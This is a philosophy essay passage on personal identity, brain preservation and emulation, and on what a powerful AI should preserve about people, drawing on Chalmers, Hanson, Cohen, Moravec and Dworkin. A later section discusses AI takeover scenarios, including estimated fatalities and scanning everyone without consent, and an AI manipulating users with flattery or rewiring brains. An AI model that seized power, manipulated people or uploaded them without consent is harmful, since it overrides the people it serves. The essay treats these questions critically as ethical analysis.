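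There is good evidence that memory doesn't depend on constant brain activity. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool patients until the heart stops and the brain shows no electrical activity. This sometimes lasts half an hour or more, and patients usually wake up with their memories. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a box. When they later switched those neurons on with light in a different box, the mice froze. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained tiny worms to respond to a smell, cooled them to a glassy state and revived them, and the worms still responded to the smell.

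But the patients and the worms came back to life, with their molecules as well as their wiring, so nobody had to read the memory out of a dead brain. Anyone who wanted to read Anna's memories from her brain after her death would first have to preserve it. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described in 2015, technicians pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It links neighbouring proteins, which holds the cells' fine structure in place. The technicians then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C. Rabbit and pig brains treated this way look well preserved under the electron microscope. The method kills any cell that was still alive, and no known treatment could revive the brain.

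Preservation can also come too late. After the car crash, Anna's brain might deteriorate for hours before anyone could begin preserving it. If she had advanced dementia, the technicians would preserve the damage it had already done.

In a survey that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie published in 2025, 70.5% of 312 neuroscientists agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents disagreed about which physical details a record would have to capture, and at how fine a scale. Their median estimate was about 40% both for the chance that someone could in principle extract long-term memories from a static record of brain structure and for the chance that a preserved brain could contain enough information for a whole brain emulation.

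These are opinions about something nobody has tried, and individual answers varied widely. The survey's authors also have a stake in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of brain preservation, and Kendziorra runs a company that sells cryopreservation. Still, 40% is surprisingly high for an idea that many people regard as science fiction. The figure isn't Anna's chance of waking up, which would also depend on how well the technicians preserved her brain, whether anyone ever built the emulation, and whether the result was Anna.

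If a preserved brain has kept all of its structure, it seems better to say that it contains the basis of the belief that Paris is in France than that it still believes this. Anna believes it even while she is asleep, but nobody can wake the preserved brain. The basis might become a belief again in something built from that brain.

### From a dead brain to a running one

To make an emulation, engineers would have to cut the preserved brain into very thin slices, image them, trace every neuron from slice to slice, and work out how each cell and synapse had behaved. A computer would then calculate the activity of all the neurons together, with a real or simulated body to supply sights and sounds. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a whole brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes.

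Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate a nervous system. John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later researchers still had only partial models of the worm. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, and worm neurons also signal through chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

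Research on the fruit fly has moved faster. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which every neuron follows the same simple electrical rule. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells, and recordings of the same tissue's activity while the mouse was alive. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

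The fly study is impressive, but it modeled what flies do in general and didn't test whether the simulation kept anything the particular fly that was imaged had learned. That matters most to Kate, because an emulation of a typical woman of seventy would be no use to her. Where Anna's scan didn't show the strength of a connection, engineers might have to fill in a typical value from other people's brains. An emulation with too many of these guesses would have the same problem as the griefbot, but at a much finer level of detail.

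### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Even a flawless emulation faces the same objection as the replica, that it is only a copy, because a scanner could in principle leave Anna alive in her armchair while the emulation runs on a computer. The emulation also might not be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

David Chalmers answered both worries by imagining a slow replacement. Surgeons swap one of Anna's neurons for a tiny device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then swap another, until no original neurons are left. Her behaviour never changes. If she ends up without consciousness, it must have either vanished suddenly when one neuron was replaced or faded gradually. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a single neuron could make such a difference. If her consciousness faded, at some stage Anna would feel only a trace of pain yet sincerely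 complain that it was as sharp as ever, though nothing was wrong with her reasoning. He thinks it is more likely that her experience stays the same throughout. A critic can answer that people with some brain injuries are badly wrong about their own condition, or that no device could do everything a living neuron does.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers applied the same idea to identity. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Anna's brain each month for a hundred months:

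1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true every month, the person at the end is the same person as at the beginning.
3. So the person at the end is Anna.

Anna could talk to Kate throughout, and Kate would have no reason to mourn at any point. Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up, from years to hours and finally to an instant. If Anna survives the slow version, he sees no clear reason why speed should kill her, and an instant replacement looks very much like destroying a brain and starting an emulation. He considers this a serious argument that a person would survive an upload, but not a proof, because the opposing argument from the copy in the computer also seems strong to him. If he had to upload, he would choose to do it gradually.

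The second premise is only that identity is transitive, so a critic has to attack the first. As with Parfit's range of operations, a step doesn't preserve the person merely because it is small. Chalmers's case is better in one respect, because Anna's mental life doesn't change. Only the material changes, but someone who thinks she *is* her living brain will say that she is disappearing at 1% a month while her memories and habits carry on.

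The surgeons might also keep the old neurons and put them back together in another room. The woman there would have Anna's original brain and the same memories up to the first operation, while the woman with the devices would have lived through every month since, and both would ask for Kate. A defender of gradual replacement would say that Anna is the woman whose mental life never stopped, and McMahan could say that she is the one with the original brain. Parfit would probably tell Kate that there was nothing further to find out about which woman was Anna.

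The argument from gradual replacement is weaker for a preserved brain than for a living one. If Anna's brain has been stored at −135 °C for eighty years, she can't talk to her daughter while surgeons replace her neurons. The claim that an emulation of that brain would be Anna assumes that sudden replacement preserves her as slow replacement would, and that she survives a long interval without thought. Sleep and cold surgery suggest that a pause alone needn't be fatal, but in both cases the same brain wakes up.

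## What an AI should preserve about people

Kate can decide which of her mother's letters to keep. A powerful enough AI might one day make decisions like that for everybody. If its makers told it to preserve humanity, it could store human DNA, keep living people alive, archive what they have written and recorded, run emulations of their brains, or build successors that share human values. It might have to choose before anyone knows how to emulate a brain. Saad (2025) says that AI companies are making impressive progress towards artificial general intelligence, while detailed human brain emulations may be decades away.

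The table shows whether each option would save anyone who exists now, according to the main views of what a person is. The entries for emulations cover only cases where the scan destroys the brain and the emulation is accurate and conscious.

| What the AI keeps | If a person is a living organism | An embodied mind | A chain of mental links, with any reliable cause | A life among other people | A soul |
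|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genome, or a species regrown from it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, barring reincarnation |
| Living people, with their minds intact | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Records | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, because too few links survive | Nobody | Nobody |
| Emulations | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone scanned | Perhaps, if they take up the same lives | Impossible to tell |
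| Successors with human values | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The narrow version of the psychological view, which requires the mind to continue through its normal cause, has the same implications as the embodied mind account.

### A species with none of us in it

Suppose an AI takes a blood sample from every person on Earth. Eight billion genomes at 750 megabytes each take up six exabytes, or far less if the AI records only the differences between people. It then covers the planet with factories, and everyone dies. A thousand years later, it builds new cells from its records and grows babies in artificial wombs.

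The human species exists again, and one of the babies has Anna's genome. But she is only Anna's twin, born much later. She has never met Kate, who died with everyone else, and she will speak whatever language the machines teach her. The AI has preserved the species but none of the people who died. 404 Media's *Babies Born from Dead Parents Will Increase with New Tech* covers something similar on a small scale, the conception of children from the frozen eggs or sperm of people who have died, as with Diane Blood's sons.

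The new babies may have good lives, so growing them could well be better than leaving the planet to the factories. But it would do nothing for the eight billion people who died.

An AI could arguably obey an order to "preserve humanity", or keep a promise to spare it, by storing a room full of DNA, but that wouldn't keep a promise to spare each of us. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, uses "we" and "humanity" as if everyone agreed on what they meant, though it admits that people have long argued about identity.

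### Are AIs our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should care less about DNA. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been cultural. We are now giving AIs our laughter, friendship, law and love of liberty, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they build.

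Hanson compares people who fear AI with someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case settlers in space eventually outnumber the people who stayed and kill them. No such settlers exist yet, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as a rival tribe. They would be our descendants, and evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier, similar thing helped to cause. He was replying to some critics who said he was using the word only as a metaphor. By this definition, a novel is its author's descendant. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, that counts too, though such a line soon dies out. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of our features,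 need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

Readers of the post objected that biologists use the word "descendant" more narrowly, and that broadening its meaning gives us no reason to extend our feelings to whatever else it then covers. One said that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such. But we can accept Hanson's use of the word. Anna's grandson is her descendant by any definition, and she is still dead after the car crash. Likewise, if AIs with human values replaced eight billion people, those people would still have died, even if the AIs were all our descendants.

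Parents don't usually have to die so that their children can exist, so it wouldn't help Hanson to reply that every generation dies and makes way for the next. His argument from natural selection doesn't help either, because an explanation of why we indulge our descendants isn't a reason to give up our lives for them.

More recently, others have welcomed AI successors. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that succession by digital minds or augmented humans was inevitable, and that we could choose to see them as our offspring. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that a host at a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead,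 which is not yet possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued against building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the book's website, quotes a speaker who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since we had predecessors too. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to non-human minds as such, but they expect an AI built with today's methods to care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile, so our values would die with us. Their objection would lose its force if engineers learned to pass those values on, even though the people would still be lost.

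### Trading people for better ones

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason to refuse to be replaced by successors, even if they would be kinder and happier than we are. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable, though he doesn't think this bias outweighs everything else. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews separates three ideas in his essay. Something may matter because of its relationship to particular people, as Anna's chipped teapot matters to Kate. It may matter as the particular valuable thing it is, as an old church might even to a stranger. And we should accept some things as they come to us, without trying to reshape them.

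Consequentialists, who think we should always bring about the best outcome, can explain many of Cohen's cases. According to *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), they can count a thing's history as part of its value. A splendid new church would lack the old one's eight centuries of history, so it might not be more valuable.

This reply is less convincing when applied to people. The successors would have histories of their own, and in time much longer ones than ours. The reply also misses that killing Anna to make room for a happier woman is wrong because of what it does to her, not because the world loses something with an interesting past. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers a version of conservatism that he calls object-affecting. Roughly, on this view we should consider what happens to the existing thing as well as how much value the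 world contains. That suits people better than it suits churches, because killing Anna is bad for her and she can object.

Cohen's argument counts against replacing people with successors, but it leaves open whether an emulation would be a replacement. If an emulation of Anna would be Anna, then an AI that emulated her would have kept the particular person, as Cohen wanted.

### Minds without living bodies

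The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, thinks it would be Anna. He thinks a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He called this view pattern identity and set it out again in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He compares a person to a message. In his view, a sentence printed many times is still one sentence, and it survives as long as a copy exists or someone remembers it well enough to write it down again.

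By the same reasoning, if a machine makes two exact copies of Anna, they are one person at first, and someone who destroys one immediately hasn't killed anybody. But the copies begin to differ as soon as they live separate lives. Moravec says anyone who let both live for a year and then killed one would be a murderer. He admits it is hard to say when one person has become two. In his view, a backup made the evening before the crash would save most of Anna.

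A sentence can have many instances, as can the type "Mary Smith" in Williams's objection. Anna doesn't seem to be like that, because two women in different rooms are two women, even if they haven't yet had different thoughts. *Pattern Identity*, a critique of Moravec, also asks what evidence there is that anyone could transfer a mind.

Moravec also applies his own test rather loosely. One of his proposals for transferring a mind is a computer worn like a pair of glasses, which would watch you for most of your life and learn to predict everything you do. When you die, someone would install it in a mechanical body, and it would take over your life. But like a griefbot with much better data, the computer would have learned how you behave, and it may not reproduce the process in your head that Moravec says is you.

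Three years later, in *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that he expected people to merge memories with one another after the transfer and swap their own skills for better ones, until each of them mostly remembered other people's experiences. He thought that life, death and identity would then lose their present meaning. An AI that did this to everyone could keep every memory of the storm on the ferry without preserving Anna. A chain of mental links might connect her to the merged mind, but similar chains would connect millions of other people to it.

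The bioethicist John Harris also argued, in *The “Life” of the Mind* (2024), that a person needn't be biologically alive. Following Locke, he counts as a person any self-conscious being, whatever it is made of, that can reason and reflect. He thinks a machine person whose program and memories were in storage would be suspended rather than dead.

But Harris also says that the main injustice of death is that it denies someone a future. If an AI stored scans of eight billion people and never ran them, those people would be denied a future as completely as the dead are. So even if Harris is right about suspension, the AI would have saved them only if someone eventually ran the scans.

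### What a scan costs, and what it risks

Soares doubts that an AI with little interest in us would keep backups of humans, though some people think it would, perhaps to trade with aliens. He thinks a weak preference for humans would probably become distorted, so the AI would end up wanting something other than the people who exist now. He also expects most ways of making the backups to involve a step that most people would call death. He grants that the word "death" becomes unclear if aliens restore someone billions of years later, or alter her mind first.

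Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less pessimistic. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers what would happen if AIs that acted against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He thinks the AIs might spare people because doing so would take such a small share of their resources. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, and that keeping them only as emulations would take perhaps a trillionth.

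One reader replied that a slight preference needn't get any share of the budget. Someone who likes peaches far more than apples spends all her fruit money on peaches, rather than setting aside one per cent for apples. Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up that small share.

His figures also matter if the AI does care about us but is unsure what a person is. Scanning everyone and disposing of the bodies would save it less than a billionth of its resources, and if the animalists are right, it would kill everyone.

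Suppose the AI divides its confidence among five views as follows. The other columns show how much each view adds to the chance that a person survives. The example assumes that if a person is a soul, the soul is equally likely to follow the emulation or to stay with a body that will never be conscious again.

| View | Invented confidence | Keep her alive, mind intact | Destroy the brain, run a perfect emulation | Keep the body alive, never conscious again |
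|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Embodied mind | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Mental links, normal cause only | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Mental links, any reliable cause | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Soul | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| **Chance that she survives** | | **100%** | **30%** | **30%** |

The 30% for emulation is close to the share of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey who thought someone would survive uploading. It applies only if the technology works perfectly. If there were a 60% chance that the emulation was accurate and conscious, the figure would fall to 18%.

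The first option counts as survival on every view in the table, so it doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Even an AI that was 90% sure a perfect emulation would be the same person should hesitate to scan eight billion people. If the other views were right, all of them would die, and a 10% chance of that means 800 million expected deaths.

An AI that could emulate Anna's brain could probably also keep her body healthy, so she might not have to risk uploading to live much longer. If her body had only forty years left and an emulation would run for 1,400, a 30% chance of survival would be worth 420 years on average. But *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a 2026 post, describes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes that a superintelligence could permanently lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old. If that risk is about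 0.07% a year, people would live for about 1,400 years on average, in their own bodies. Anna could also upload later, whereas nobody could restore a brain that the scanner had destroyed.

Even if she lived for 1,400 years, she might not still be herself at the end. In the example with 1,000 mental features, no direct links were left after forty years. Someone who thinks connectedness is what matters might not place much value on surviving into the distant centuries, in either kind of body.

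The calculation is different for someone who is about to die anyway. If doctors can do nothing more for Anna, a 30% or even an 18% chance is better than none, and preserving her brain after her death can't shorten her life. So uncertainty about identity is a reason to offer emulation to the dying and not to impose it on the healthy.

### Asking first

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consented or would accept it on reflection. That is a sensible way to judge whether someone has been wronged, but consent can't change what Anna is. If she is an organism, she dies in the scanner even if she consented.

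Harris says that the only thing wrong with dying is doing it when you don't want to. Anna's consent may not meet that standard. If she agreed because she expected to wake up in the computer, and animalism is true, then she never agreed to die. Her consent would mean much only if someone told her beforehand that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive.

The AI couldn't check afterwards by asking the emulation, just as we couldn't settle the matter by asking the teletransporter's passengers. Consent also wouldn't mean much if the AI had made death the only alternative. Anna should be able to say no and go on living as she was.

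### Keeping people without keeping them still

Suppose an AI decides Anna was at her best at seventy, just before her diagnosis. Every night it resets her brain to the way it was then. She never forgets Kate, and every morning she hopes her grandson will finish school. In June he does, and she cries at the ceremony, but the next morning she doesn't remember it and hopes again that he will finish.

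The AI has kept Anna's hope, but she can never see it fulfilled for more than a day. She wanted the boy to finish, and after that she would presumably have wanted something else for him. An AI that cares about her hopes has to leave her a future where they can come true or fail, and where she can give them up.

An AI should leave people free to change their beliefs too. Suppose that when Anna started teaching, she believed girls were bad at chemistry. Then, in her second year, a girl got the best chemistry marks in the school. If an AI had kept Anna's beliefs from changing, it would have preserved a mistake and made her a worse teacher.

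It doesn't follow that an AI may change people however it likes. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. A religious conversion might change someone just as much, but we don't call it a death. The convert has usually thought about something they heard or lived through, whereas the rewired person's old beliefs played no part in producing the new ones.

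Persuasion by an AI could fall anywhere between the two. If Kate asks an assistant whether she should leave her job, it can give her facts and arguments, or it can work out which kind of flattery she never resists and use it. Only the facts and arguments leave the decision to her. An assistant that assumes she still wants what she wanted last year doesn't leave it to her either, though it does less harm than a nightly reset.

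### Margo's sandwiches

If people change, an AI may have to decide which version of someone to obey. Ronald Dworkin raised this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993) using Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described two years earlier. She read mysteries, but her place in the book changed randomly from day to day. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and the student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

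Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while she was well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. She now has dementia and catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thinks respecting her autonomy means following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes someone's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer judge her life as a whole, so he thinks her earlier judgement still has authority.

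Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a reply published in 1995. Many people, she says, take life a day at a time and don't think of it as a whole that a bad ending could spoil. They may sign such a document knowing little about what dementia is like, and once they have it they can't reconsider as a healthy person can. She also draws on Parfit to argue that if few mental links remain between the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia, it isn't clear why one should decide whether the other lives.

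In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska challenged an assumption of Dworkin's by arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely enjoy them, long after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. A man may still think it important to be useful, even if he can't say what he did last year. If he still values things in this way, his present wishes deserve more respect than Dworkin gives them.

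The theories of identity don't settle the dispute. If the two Margos are different people, the document is one woman's order to let another die. If they are the same person, as an animalist would say, the woman who signed it has a better claim to decide, but she would also lose the sandwiches and mysteries. Schechtman's narrative view gives Dworkin some support, while Strawson, who doesn't experience his life as a story, has less reason to agree with him.

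It seems best to treat Margo's pneumonia, as long as she is enjoying her life and isn't resisting treatment. Earlier wishes should count for more when following them does the person little harm now. If Anna always said that nobody should read her diaries, the nurses shouldn't read them, even if she no longer knows what a diary is.

AI will make this problem more common. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's writing to predict which treatment the patient would have chosen. Its predictions might well be more accurate than a tired daughter's. But a model of Anna at seventy might predict that she would have hated spending her days humming in a chair, even though she now enjoys it. Even if the model is right about what she used to think, the doctors still have to decide whether her earlier views should determine her treatment.

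### What the dead can ask for

Suppose Anna asked her daughter Kate to burn her letters, and Kate gave them to the griefbot company instead. Kate seems to have wronged her mother, but if Anna no longer exists, it is hard to see whom Kate wronged.

*What Do We Owe Our Dead?* (Cooperman, 2026) recounts an argument about this between the novelist Julian Barnes and his brother, a philosopher, after their mother died. The brother thought it was irrational to do what she would have wanted, since she no longer wanted anything. Barnes replied that they had to do something with her body, and that they hoped others would follow their wishes too.

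Barnes's second reason treats respect for the dead as a kind of bargain among the living. That may explain why the practice is useful, but it doesn't explain how Anna herself could be harmed. In 1984 George Pitcher suggested that the harm is to the person who was once alive. Suppose Anna spends her last five years writing a book, and Kate burns the only copy after the funeral. The fire makes it true that Anna spent those years working for nothing, though nobody could have known it then. It doesn't cause her any pain in the past, but she had a strong interest in her work not being wasted.

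If Pitcher is right, people can have a claim on what others do with their words and faces after they die. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI avatar of Joaquin Oliver, whom a gunman had killed at his school in Florida in 2018, when he was seventeen. The avatar called for stronger gun laws and for safe spaces for conversation. According to Cooperman, the media critic Parker Molloy objected that teenagers don't talk this way and that the dead can't consent. Joaquin might have agreed with every word, but he never had a chance to check what the avatar said in his name.

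Daniel Dennett did have that chance. According to Karpus and Strasser, the agreement for his replica also barred anyone outside the project from using the replica. Few people make such arrangements, so an AI that comes across a dead woman's messages will usually have to guess what she would have allowed. It could reasonably let her daughter read and search them, but it should have better evidence of the mother's wishes before it generates new speech in her name.

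The claims of the dead have limits, because honouring them can't bring anyone back. Suppose an AI has only enough power left to run either the complete archive of Anna's life or the ventilator of a stranger who will recover within a week. It should run the ventilator, because Anna isn't in the archive, though Kate would have reason to grieve for it.
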